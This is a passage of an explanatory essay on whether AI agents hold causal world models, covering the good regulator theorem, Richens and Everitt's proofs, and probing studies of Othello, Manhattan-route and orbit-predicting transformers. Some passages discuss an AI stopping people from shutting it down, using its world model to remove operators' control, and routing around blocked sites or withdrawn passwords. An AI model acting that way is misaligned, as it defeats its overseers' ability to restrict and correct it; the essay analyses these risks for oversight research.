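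Some safety researchers doubt that investigators could do the same with AI. An airliner has many parts, but engineers understand them and can test them separately. An AI agent may be little more than a network with some ordinary software around it, and the failures people fear most would start inside the network. On this view, making an agent safe is more like guarding against a disloyal employee than engineering an aircraft. One researcher replied that this reflects what people don't yet know how to do, and that alignment research exists to change it. LeCun's proposed design might also be easier to take apart, because it has separate components for predicting, planning and checking. The objection is strong against today's language models, which LeCun doesn't defend, but harder to judge for a design nobody has yet built at the level he has in mind.

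Repeated refinement also requires people to survive the failures and remain able to correct the system. TIME's editors added a note to the interview that aviation reached its present safety through trial and error that killed thousands of passengers. But after a crash, regulators could still ground the other aircraft. LeCun's critics fear that a sufficiently capable AI could stop people from taking it out of service. He answers that developers would test weaker versions first, and that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. The first answer holds only if weaker versions fail in ways that reveal how stronger ones will fail. Earlier use doesn't always reveal later failures, since Ariane 4's software gave no trouble until engineers put it on a faster rocket.

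*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) accepts that demand for reliable agents will push companies to spend more on safety, but argues that AI is developing faster than markets and institutions can adapt. Proposed Issue 03 includes the option of running a system in "shadow operations" to collect data from real conditions without risking lives. This works well for a network that suggests an altitude, because people can compare its suggestions with what the crew did, but it shows less about an agent whose actions change what happens next.

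The jet-engine comparison is weakest on the design domain, the range of conditions in which a system must work. An engine maker can list the temperatures, altitudes and speeds its engine must handle, and can test it for bird strikes on the ground. Nobody can write such a list for a system that accepts any request. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun similarly says that language models face infinitely many questions, and that there is always a long tail that training didn't cover. EASA's framework covers only AI built for specific jobs, and EASA considers artificial general intelligence beyond what anyone can currently certify. If regulators treated general systems like jet engines, they would, for now, refuse to approve them.

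LeCun's guardrails partly address this, because they limit what a system may cause instead of listing every situation it may meet. A planning system would predict the result of each possible action and reject those that cross a limit. The safety of his design therefore depends on how accurately the system predicts the effects of its actions. If it wrongly predicts that an action is harmless, the guardrail will let it through, just as MCAS acted on a false angle-of-attack reading.

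## What it takes to have a causal model of the world

LeCun's guardrails would work only in a system that can predict the effects of its actions, which requires some kind of causal model. It is surprisingly hard to tell whether a system has one, even for a thermostat. A thermostat switches a heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. Someone who knew that heaters warm rooms would do the same, but the thermostat contains only a temperature sensor and a switch.

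### What the good regulator theorem proves

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a paper titled *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. The theorem in the paper is much weaker than the title, but people still apply the title's claim to thermostats. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025), for example, describes a thermostat as a model that returns the room to a set temperature.

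Conant and Ashby imagined a regulator that responds to the state of a system. The state and the response together determine an outcome, and the best regulator makes that outcome as predictable as possible. They measured unpredictability as entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same. In this invented example, the regulator knows the weather and sets a heater, and the table gives the resulting room temperature.

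| Weather | Heater off | Heater low | Heater high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 12°C | 16°C | 20°C |
| Mild | 16°C | 20°C | 24°C |
| Warm | 20°C | 24°C | 28°C |

The best regulator sets the heater to high in cold weather, low in mild weather and off in warm weather. The room is then always at 20°C, so the entropy of its temperature is zero. Each kind of weather has its own setting, so someone who saw only the heater's setting could work out the weather. This is roughly what Conant and Ashby meant by calling a regulator a model.

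Another regulator could do equally well without being a model in this sense. If the room had two identical heaters, the regulator could toss a coin in mild weather to choose between them, and the weather would no longer determine its response. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the theorem covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex", in Conant and Ashby's term.

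The model can also contain no information about the weather. In a room so well insulated that it stays at 20°C in any weather, the best regulator can leave the heater off permanently. This counts as a model because it is a fixed response to each kind of weather. The theorem also doesn't directly describe a thermostat, which measures the room's temperature, not the weather. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) describes the theorem's premises as highly unlikely to hold in real settings.

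### The internal model principle

In 1976 the control engineers Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved a narrower result that engineers can use, called the internal model principle. It applies to linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes and add together. If a controller must eliminate an error completely, and keep doing so when details of the controlled system change slightly, it must contain a copy of whatever process generates the disturbances and targets it has to handle.

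Suppose it is 0°C outside, and a room loses 100 watts of heat for every degree it is above that. One controller supplies 900 watts for every degree the room is below 20°C. The room settles at 18°C, where it gains and loses 1,800 watts. The controller can never bring the room to 20°C, because at that temperature it would supply no heat.

A second controller gradually raises the power while the room is below 20°C and lowers it while the room is above. It can settle only at 20°C, where it holds the power at 2,000 watts. If someone opens a window and the heat loss doubles, the first controller lets the room fall to about 16.4°C, while the second brings it back to 20°C. The second works because it stores a number that stays constant when there is no error, so it can match a steady heat loss. To completely cancel the effect of a daily rise and fall in the outside temperature, a controller would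 need a component that oscillates once a day.

This is a real model inside the device, but it represents only how the disturbance behaves over time, not the walls, the window or the fact that heaters produce heat. The principle is also harder to apply outside linear systems. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) lists several technical conditions, including a form of stability, under which engineers can build a nonlinear controller around an internal model.

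### Does the model belong to the device or to someone else?

The causal model behind a thermostat, like the one behind the rule for switching on a wing heater in ice, may exist only in its engineer's head. Virgo and colleagues suggest that it may instead be in the head of whoever is observing the device.

Suppose a thermostat is meant to keep a room between 19°C and 25°C. The room warms by one degree a minute with the heater on and cools at the same rate with it off. The thermostat switches the heater off at 24°C and on at 20°C. Once this cycle is running, the heater is on only when the room is between 20°C and 23°C, and off only when it is between 21°C and 24°C.

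An observer can treat these ranges as the thermostat's beliefs. While the heater is on, the attributed belief is that the room is between 20°C and 23°C. A person with that belief would expect 21°C to 24°C after another minute of heating. If the sensor then reads 24°C, the heater goes off and the attributed belief becomes 21°C to 24°C, which is consistent with the reading. If it reads 22°C, the heater stays on and the attributed belief remains 20°C to 23°C. This is vaguer than the reading justifies, but the definition allows forgetting. Since both ranges lie within the required limits, the attributed belief always implies that the thermostat is succeeding.

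Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can always attribute beliefs to a device that keeps a system within set limits, if the device starts in a suitable state. These beliefs can be trivial, because the theorem covers even a doorstop, which has one state and therefore one belief, that the door is where it should be. They contrast this with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue and determine what to investigate next. Most systems fall somewhere in between. They also say that different observers can attribute different goals and beliefs to the same system.

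Other work in this line is just as permissive about what counts as having a model. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) covers decision problems in which an agent sees only part of the world. It shows that an observer can interpret even a machine with no outputs as modelling its own influence on its surroundings. Nearly everything has a model in this sense, so having one can't distinguish fixed-rule automation from a general-purpose agent.

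### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

A stricter test is to change the world and check whether the system responds. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would not adjust if the pipe were wider.

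Their main example is a mouse on ice, with a square to its left and another to its right. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75. If it goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If the mouse goes left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.3, compared with 0.7 if it goes right. Now suppose the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse ends up on its chosen side only a quarter of the time. The two chances swap, so a mouse that knows about the change should go left. Because the cheese has not moved, only a mouse that responds to the effects of its own actions would switch.

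Kenton and colleagues apply the same test to a thermostat whose heater somebody has altered so that it cools. The thermostat would keep switching it on in a cold room and make the room colder, so it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built it differently. The thermostat and its designers together therefore count as an agent. The same reasoning gives these results for other systems:

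| System | Change to the effects of its actions | Would it act differently? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The heater cools the room | No |
| MCAS | The nose-down command raises the nose | No, it would keep raising the nose |
| Network trained by reward, weights now frozen | Its outputs do something else | Generally only after retraining |
| Planning system that can revise its predictions | The heater cools the room | Yes, once it has information about the change |

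People do any adapting for the thermostat and MCAS. Kenton and colleagues attribute the network's adapting to its training process, which would have produced a different policy in a different world. A language model with frozen weights is harder to classify because it can read that a command now deletes files instead of copying them, and stop using the command without retraining.

The test can also reveal influence that designers overlooked. Earlier researchers proposed a recommendation system that would choose content by predicting clicks from a model of the user's original opinions, and argued that it would have no incentive to change those opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on how the user model was built. If engineers fitted it to past clicks, it already reflects how people change after seeing recommendations. The system would then choose different content if people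 changed differently, which is evidence that its influence on them is goal-directed.

### What adapting to changes requires

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, two of Kenton's co-authors, later proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024) that an agent can adapt well only if it has learned a causal model.

In this setting, an agent sees some facts about its environment and makes one decision. The decision and the environment determine a score, but the decision doesn't change the environment. Sorting patients by risk and labelling a photograph both fit this description, but flying an aircraft does not.

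The environment then changes from outside. A change might set a variable to a fixed value, shift it by a fixed amount or swap its yes and no values. It might also be a random choice among several such changes. The agent knows which change has occurred but can't retrain or experiment. Its regret (its shortfall in average score) must stay below a limit δ after every such change.

Richens and Everitt prove three things:

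- If δ is zero, the agent's decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects the score. This includes which variables cause which, and how strongly.
- If δ is small, someone can still reconstruct an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to δ. Weak causal links may be missing.
- Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to choose well after any such change, and an approximate one is enough to choose nearly as well.

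The proof uses the fact that a perfectly adapting agent changes its decision at exactly the point where a different decision becomes better. This point depends on probabilities in the environment, so an investigator who finds it can calculate those probabilities.

### An example with two variables

Suppose an advisory system recommends either a normal or a fast landing approach. A fast approach always scores 9. A normal approach scores 10 with a clean wing and 5 with ice on it. If the probability of ice is *p*, a normal approach scores 10 − 5*p* on average, so a fast approach is better when *p* exceeds 20%.

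The two environmental variables are cloud and ice. The system receives no measurement of either, only information about what someone has changed. An investigator knows the scores and the system's recommendations, but not how cloud and ice are related. The investigator sets up lotteries that make one change with probability *q* and another otherwise, and increases *q* until the recommendation switches.

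| With probability *q* | Otherwise | Switch | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the aircraft in cloud | Clear the wing of ice | Normal to fast at *q* = 0.25 | Cloud produces ice with probability 0.2 / 0.25 = 80% |
| Put the aircraft in clear air | Cover the wing with ice | Fast to normal at *q* = 0.8 | The second change alone gives a 20% chance of ice, so clear air produces none |
| Change nothing | Clear the wing of ice | Normal to fast at *q* = 0.5 | Ice is present on 0.2 / 0.5 = 40% of ordinary flights |

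Putting the aircraft in cloud changes the chance of ice, so cloud causes ice. Richens and Everitt's models contain no loops, so ice can't also cause cloud. Since ice occurs on 40% of ordinary flights and 80% of flights in cloud, half of ordinary flights must be in cloud. The investigator has now worked out the complete causal model from only the scores and the recommendations.

The cloud could be replaced with a warning light that comes on when there is ice and sometimes when there isn't. If the frequencies stay the same, the light is on for half of ordinary flights, and 80% of those have ice. A log of ordinary flights would look the same in both cases. But switching the light on or off by hand leaves the chance of ice at 40%. If someone forces the light off, a system that learned only the correlation will recommend a normal approach, as it would for a clean wing. That scores 8 on average,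 while a fast approach scores 9, so the system's regret is 1. A system with no regret has to treat the light and the cloud differently.

Allowing the system a small amount of regret makes the estimate less precise. If the regret limit is 0.05 points, the system may recommend either approach when the chance of ice is between 19% and 21%. A switch at *q* = 0.25 in the first lottery then shows only that cloud produces ice between 76% and 84% of the time. With a limit of 0.25 points, the range is 60% to 100%.

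### How much the proof assumes

The agent has to cope with changes to every variable that matters, including combinations that might never occur, such as an iced wing in clear air. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have some causal knowledge but a less complete model.

The theorems also assume that decisions don't alter the environment, which excludes most control tasks. According to the paper, the theorems could probably be extended to those tasks, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs. The results hold for "almost all" environments, which leaves out finely balanced exceptions. For instance, if a variable changes only how widely the scores vary and never their average, the best decision stays the same, so the variable can't be inferred from it.

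The result also limits what training can achieve. The log of ordinary flights isn't enough to distinguish the cloud from the warning light, so no training method can produce a reliably adaptable system from that kind of data alone, however much of it there is. Training would require data from flights on which someone had changed something, or some prior assumption about causes.

### Goals with many steps

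*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose actions change the environment. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent always sees the current one, and every state can be reached from every other. A world model here is a list of the probabilities that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

The agent receives goals made up of sub-goals that it must achieve in order. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, *n*. A failure allowance δ limits how far the agent may fall short of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.9, it must succeed at least a tenth as often as that agent on every goal up to depth *n*.

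Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door with probability 0.7, and an investigator wants to infer this probability from the robot's choices. Before pushing the door ten times, the robot must press one of two buttons. If it presses A, it succeeds if the door opens at most *k* times. If it presses B, it succeeds if the door opens more than *k* times.

| *k* | Chance of success with A | Chance of success with B | Best button |
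|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 35% | 65% | B |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | A |

The best robot switches buttons when *k* reaches 7, so the investigator can estimate that the door opens about seven times in ten without seeing inside the robot or watching it push the door. More pushes would give a more precise estimate but make the goal deeper. Ten pushes give a depth of 21, because each requires reaching the door and then getting a result.

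If the true probability is *p*, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered value is at most

√[ 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For an event with a probability of 0.5, this gives:

| Goal depth *n* | Failure allowance δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 501 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 5,001 | 0.9 | 0.03 |
| 5,001 | 0 | 0.01 |

Even an agent that fails far more often than it should must therefore encode an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. With *p* = 0.01, a depth of 101 and no failure allowance, the error can be 0.014, which is larger than the probability, so an agent could meet the standard and still treat a one-in-a-hundred accident as impossible.

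A second theorem covers agents that care only about the next step. These agents can choose perfectly without such a model because they need to know only which action is best, not how likely it is to work. An agent choosing between a lever that works 90% of the time and one that works 80% of the time would pick the same lever if the figures were 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover any information about the probabilities from such an agent's choices.

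In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that intelligent behaviour could emerge without internal representations, because a robot can use the world as its own model. Richens and colleagues conclude that this can't be true of agents that handle long and varied goals. It may still be true of simpler agents. A thermostat has one goal and responds only to the current temperature, so their theorem gives no reason to expect it to contain a model.

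### Why new environments require more knowledge than new tasks

Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with the earlier one and find that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than taking on new goals in the same environment.

Suppose ice and a warning light are both part of the environment's state, and an agent knows how likely each combination is after each of its actions. It can use these probabilities to plan for any goal, such as reaching a state with no ice. It doesn't need to know whether the ice turns on the light or the light produces the ice, because the probabilities are the same in both cases. But if a mechanic disconnects the light, the two explanations predict different things.

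An agent needs some causal knowledge to handle new tasks, since it must know what its own actions do. But it may not know how other parts of the environment affect one another within a single step. It could therefore succeed at a wide range of tasks and still misjudge the effect of a change its operators make to the environment, so its success is not good evidence that it will cope with such a change.

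### Is it only "as if" there were a model?

Economists and philosophers have long known how to attribute beliefs to people based on their behaviour. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that if someone's choices obey certain rules of consistency, an observer can describe them as maximising expected value according to some set of beliefs, which don't have to be true. An observer may even be able to find beliefs and preferences that fit a policy of choosing at random, which requires no knowledge. A sceptic could say that the theorems about agents show only that an observer can attribute beliefs to an agent in this way.

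Richens and colleagues answer that they recover the environment's actual probabilities, which an agent's choices contain only if the agent is competent. In the door example with *k* = 2, button A succeeds 0.16% of the time and button B the other 99.84%. A robot that chose by coin toss would have an even chance of picking A, which would put it far outside any reasonable failure allowance. This is a good reply to the random-policy objection. It also separates their result from that of Virgo and colleagues, whose theorem requires much less of a device and so implies that even a doorstop has a model.

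A narrower form of the objection still holds. An enormous table that lists the right first action for every goal would meet the standard, and someone could calculate the door's probability from it, although no entry contains a prediction about a door. The theorems apply equally to this table and to an agent that imagines the consequences of each action. Richens and colleagues accept that they have shown only that the policy encodes a model. They don't claim that the agent uses it for planning, or draw deeper conclusions about what the agent knows.

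Richens and Everitt put the point more boldly in 2024, writing that there is no robust control without "understanding". They defined understanding as having learned a causal model, so the claim restates the theorem. It leaves open whether the agent can explain its model, notice when the model is wrong or apply it to a question unlike any of its tasks. They also mentioned AlphaFold, an AI system that accurately predicts protein structures but, according to a study they cited, has not improved people's understanding of how proteins fold.

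### What overseers could do with a recovered model

Richens and colleagues hope people could extract a capable agent's model of the world and use it to check whether the agent's plans are safe. Their method needs only the agent's choices, so it would work for outsiders who can't see the weights. The recovered model should also be most accurate for agents that can pursue goals that take many steps, the ones that worry safety researchers most.

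But the method requires an agent that accepts and pursues whatever goal the investigator sets. If the agent were pursuing something else, the calculation would misinterpret its choices. Even a perfect model of the environment would not reveal the agent's own goals. Richens and Everitt's third theorem implies that the same causal model can serve any objective that depends on the same variables. If one of those variables is whether operators can interrupt the agent, knowing what affects it would be as useful to an agent trying to remove their control as to one trying to preserve it.

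Scale is another obstacle. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and even that environment has 2,000 probabilities to estimate. Nobody could list the states of an office computer network, let alone query an agent about each one. The proof also assumes that the agent sees everything relevant, and Richens and colleagues say it isn't clear what an agent must learn about the things it can't see.

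The test partly answers the complaint that no real system is as competent as the theorem requires. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the formal guarantee no longer applied to them, but the method still worked well on average. For agents trained on 10,000 steps of experience, the mean error fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 with goals of depth 600. However, the researchers had built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The test therefore shows that the method can find a model known to be there, but not that a network trained without an explicit model will develop one.

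## Testing trained models for a model of the world

The theorems about world models hold only for agents with a certain level of competence, so they can't establish what a particular trained network has learned. Researchers have tested this directly by training networks on sequences from small worlds whose rules they know completely, including the board game Othello, the streets of Manhattan and the orbits of planets. In these three experiments, the network was a transformer, the kind used in today's language models, and it was trained to predict the next item in a sequence.

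### Othello: a board the network never saw

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour, so one move can alter squares all over the board.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained networks only on lists of moves. An arbitrary symbol stood for each playable square, and nothing in the data indicated which squares were neighbours or that there was a board. One network learned from about 112,000 championship games, and another from 20 million games of random legal moves.

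On new games, the network trained on random games had an illegal move as its top prediction 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship network and 93.29% for an untrained one. Li and colleagues also trained a network on data that excluded all games beginning at C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so it can't have been repeating memorized games.

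The researchers used probes to test whether the networks kept track of the board. A probe is a small model trained to read a fact from another network's activations, the numbers that network's units output while it processes an input. These probes were trained to read whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe of the random-game network was wrong on only 1.7% of squares.

That probe was a small neural network. Linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activations, were wrong on more than 20% of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than its colour. If *m* is 1 for that player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and *t* is 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, then a disc is black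 when *m* × *t* = 1. No weighted sum of *m* and *t* separates black from white in all four cases, so a linear probe for colour can fail even if the activations contain both numbers. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to read "mine", "yours" or "empty", accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%.

### Why edits are stronger evidence than probes

A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. In Li and colleagues' control experiment, a probe of an untrained network was wrong on only about 26% of squares, although nearly all of that network's moves were illegal. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong on 47%. Even an untrained network's activations retain some information about past moves, which a probe can extract.

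The researchers therefore changed the activations and checked whether the predicted moves changed. They gave the network part of a game and picked a square, for example one with a white disc. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe read that disc as black, then let the network finish its calculation. If the network did not use this information, its predictions would still fit the real board.

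The network's predictions suited the edited board. If that board had eight legal moves, for example, the researchers took the network's top eight predictions and counted the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included. Judged against the edited board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. The method also worked on boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, which the network can't have memorized. Errors on those boards fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

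Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a much simpler edit, adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations. They also used this edit to erase a disc, which cut the errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

Probing observes the network and editing intervenes on it, which Pearl calls seeing and doing. The edits show that the network's record of the board affects its moves, but they don't show that the network can predict the effects of a change to the game. A record of the current state is not a world model in the sense Richens and colleagues use.

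The internal board also doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where a probe could read the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may use a shortcut, because late in the game few squares are empty and a larger share of them are legal moves. But editing the internal board still changed the network's moves in late positions, so it probably uses both methods.

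### Manhattan: two routes to the same corner

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to give directions in Manhattan. Their map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and they wrote each route as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from 2.9 million shortest routes between real taxi pick-up and drop-off points. Another learned from 31 million shortest routes calculated after the researchers randomly altered street lengths to imitate traffic. A third learned from 91 million random walks.

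All three networks did very well by the usual measures. Nearly every next turn they chose was legal, and 96–99% of their complete routes between new pairs of points were valid. The first network found the shortest route 97% of the time.

However, legal next steps are weak evidence that a system has a good model of the world. Suppose players drop discs into a grid with 7 columns and 1,000 rows, and the only rule is that nobody may use a full column. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no count of the discs will choose legally in more than 99% of positions. The missing count matters only once a column is full, which may be hundreds of moves later.

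Vafa and colleagues devised a stricter test. Two taxis at the same corner with the same destination can legally follow the same directions, whatever routes they took to get there. Suppose one taxi drove north and then east, and the other drove east and then north. If the network gives "north, north, west" a reasonable probability after the first route and almost none after the second, it is treating one corner as two places. The researchers generated 30 continuations after one route, and the network failed if any turn in them had a probability of 1% or less after the other.

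| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe reads the current intersection | Same corner treated alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 100% | 92% | 5% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% |

The figures in the second column are rounded, and no network was perfect. The random-walk network would have scored 100% in the last column if the researchers had compared only the next turn, because its inconsistencies appeared further along the route.

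The researchers also drew the map that each network's routes implied. Their program used real streets wherever it could and invented one only when a route required it. The map for the random-walk network included streets labelled northwest that headed east, and others that would have needed flyovers. When the researchers added random mistakes to correct routes at the same rate as the network made them, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional mistakes don't explain the network's map.

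### What detours revealed

The faulty maps mattered once the networks had to deviate from their own routes. At each turn, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn from which the destination could still be reached. The table shows the share of trips that remained valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Shortest routes | Altered street lengths | Random walks |
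|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 directions, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn would cause at least one detour in roughly a third of trips. About a third of the first network's trips failed, which suggests that it rarely recovered from even one detour.

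The random-walk network probably did better because its training covered positions that no sensible route would pass through. This fits the earlier point that a system can't learn from a log of ordinary flights what will happen when somebody changes something.

The same pattern appeared in Othello, where training on random games taught a network more about the board than training on championship games, even though championship games contain better moves. Vafa and colleagues tested whether Li's two networks treated different openings alike when they led to the same board. The network trained on random games scored 98%, and the one trained on championship games scored 0%. When they replaced a tenth of the moves with random legal ones, 97% of the first network's games remained legal, compared with 5% of the second's.

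Failing to reach a destination could also be a planning problem. To address this, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) uses a later version of the taxi test, with only trips that require no more planning than those in training. It reports that networks with more layers did substantially better. Too few layers can't be the whole explanation for the earlier failures, because two of the three original networks already had 48. The benchmark is still used, for example in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026).

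### Accurate orbits without the law of gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which predicted positions well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained on positions would also learn the force law.

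Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

The researchers then gave the network some examples of forces and trained it further to predict the rest. A network that already represented forces should have needed few examples. But when they supplied the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system, its predictions elsewhere were poor. They also trained it on the strength of the force in 9,000 simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its output. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all wrong. Three left out distance, including one in which the force depended on cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)).

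A control experiment showed that the task was possible, because a simple method recovered Newton's law in all five samples. The method received the true masses, positions and velocities, and copied the answers from the most similar examples.

A planet's own mass barely affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so nobody could work out the force from positions alone. The researchers allowed for this by including two known forces from each test orbit in the training data. The only remaining variable along an orbit was the distance, and the network still failed.

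A thought experiment in which the sun suddenly loses half its mass shows why the force law matters. A planet in a circular orbit has a speed given by *v*² = *GM*/*r*, where *M* is the sun's mass, *r* is the orbit's radius and *G* is a constant. It escapes if *v*² reaches 2*GM*/*r*. Halving *M* would lower the escape speed to exactly the planet's current speed, so the planet would never return. A network that only continued the curve would predict another lap of the circle, while one that calculated the force from the new mass would correctly predict the escape.

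### Did the format of the data hide the physics?

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the way Vafa's team presented the data caused much of the failure. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 symbols, and at the start of training it represented neighbouring positions no more similarly than distant ones. Even after training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates only roughly. A network without accurate distances can't calculate a force that depends on distance.

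Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. With a history of 100 positions, the network's activations encoded the size and shape of each ellipse almost perfectly, but the forces less well. It had become a better Kepler. The forces became almost perfectly readable only when the researchers limited the network to the last two positions. Over a short interval Δ*t*, Newton's laws give

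next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)²

If the network can work out the acceleration, two positions are enough for it to use this formula, but they give it very little of the curve to extrapolate from.

Yet the network with the longer history predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. This more accurate network had the poorer representation of forces, so better predictions are not reliable evidence of a better causal model.

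The reply also has weaknesses. Liu and colleagues used simpler data, with one planet orbiting a fixed sun, and their evidence comes from probes. They didn't test whether editing the forces in the activations changed the predicted orbit, although Li and colleagues ran that kind of test with the Othello board.

A similar dispute continues over Othello. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board. They consider this much stronger evidence than the earlier work. Vafa and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion by testing how networks learn a new task. They randomly assigned a 0 or 1 to each board, trained a network on 100 examples, and checked whether it gave the same answer for different sequences of moves that led to the same board. On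 a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70, and one with no previous training on Othello scored 0.71.

Both findings could be correct, because a network may contain information about the board without relying on it to learn a new task. Vafa's team took networks trained only to predict legal moves and retrained them to output the whole board. The boards they produced were often wrong but still had the right set of legal moves.

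### What these tests show about language models

Large language models differ from these networks because their training text includes maps, game rules and physics textbooks. Vafa and colleagues tested eight of them in 2024 with puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues left only one possible arrangement. The researchers then gave the models pairs of clue sets that left the same arrangements open. For example, "A is in seat 1" has the same consequences as "neither B nor C is in seat 1". A consistent model would treat the same further statements as possible after either set. GPT-4 was consistent across all the statements tried in only 21% of cases, and the best of the eight models was consistent in 53%.

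In July 2025, Vafa and colleagues reported a small test of three reasoning models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's position at 450 moments, along with 10 values of an unnamed quantity, and had to fill in the rest. The quantity was the strength of the gravitational force. In the published example, the planet starts about 27.0 units from the sun with a value of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, and finishes about 25.6 units away. A model that recognised the inverse-square law could calculate the last value as

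2.9 × 10⁻⁵ × (27.0 / 25.6)² ≈ 3.2 × 10⁻⁵

Most of the predictions were poor. But the test used only five solar systems per model, and newer models have since replaced all three. The companies also keep the weights private, so the researchers had to rely on prompts and couldn't retrain the models as they had retrained their own network.

Neither test covered what would happen if somebody changed something, so they provide only indirect evidence about how models handle interventions and counterfactuals. They can't show how well the models of late 2026 do this. Asking a language model about a familiar case, such as a sun that lost half its mass, wouldn't show it either, because a correct answer might come from a textbook. A convincing test needs an unfamiliar world or altered rules.

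*CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (Ding, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test on small networks that predict images. The researchers take a simulated scene, such as three bodies attracting one another, change one variable, such as the position of one body, and run the simulator again. The network must then pick out the resulting image from a set of candidates. In one case, adding a component that represents causes as a graph raised the share of correct choices from 11% to 41%. Across the benchmarks, prediction of unaltered scenes stayed competitive. This suggests that accuracy on unaltered scenes is a poor guide to accuracy on altered ones. However, the added component could also learn from the simulator's true state where that was available, which may account for part of the gain.

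### What a partial or better model means for control

A conventional navigation program finds routes by searching a map. If a bridge closes, somebody deletes its entry from the map, and all later routes avoid it. The taxi networks have no such entry. Before any detour, an operator of the first network would have seen legal turns and mostly shortest routes, and nothing to suggest that one unexpected turn could ruin a trip. The network also had no way to disconnect, as an autopilot can, and would have kept giving directions. Testers can expose this kind of failure by trying detours, but they have to think of the right ones.

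Blocking a website or withdrawing a password to control an agent can act like a detour, putting the agent in a situation that may be missing from its training. An agent with a partial model of the world might respond with actions that make no sense. One with a better model is more likely to find another way to finish its task, just as the random-walk network completed 97% of trips when the researchers could override half its turns. This ability is useful when a street is closed for repairs, but it can defeat a restriction meant to keep the system out.

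A better model can also give a system abilities that nobody trained or tested. The Othello network, for example, could find legal moves on boards that can't occur in the game. This is harmless in a system that only lists moves, but operators of an agent with access to tools would need limits that hold even against methods they hadn't foreseen. They would also need to know what the agent was trying to achieve. Researchers found with an agent trained on the video game CoinRun that a model of the world doesn't determine this.

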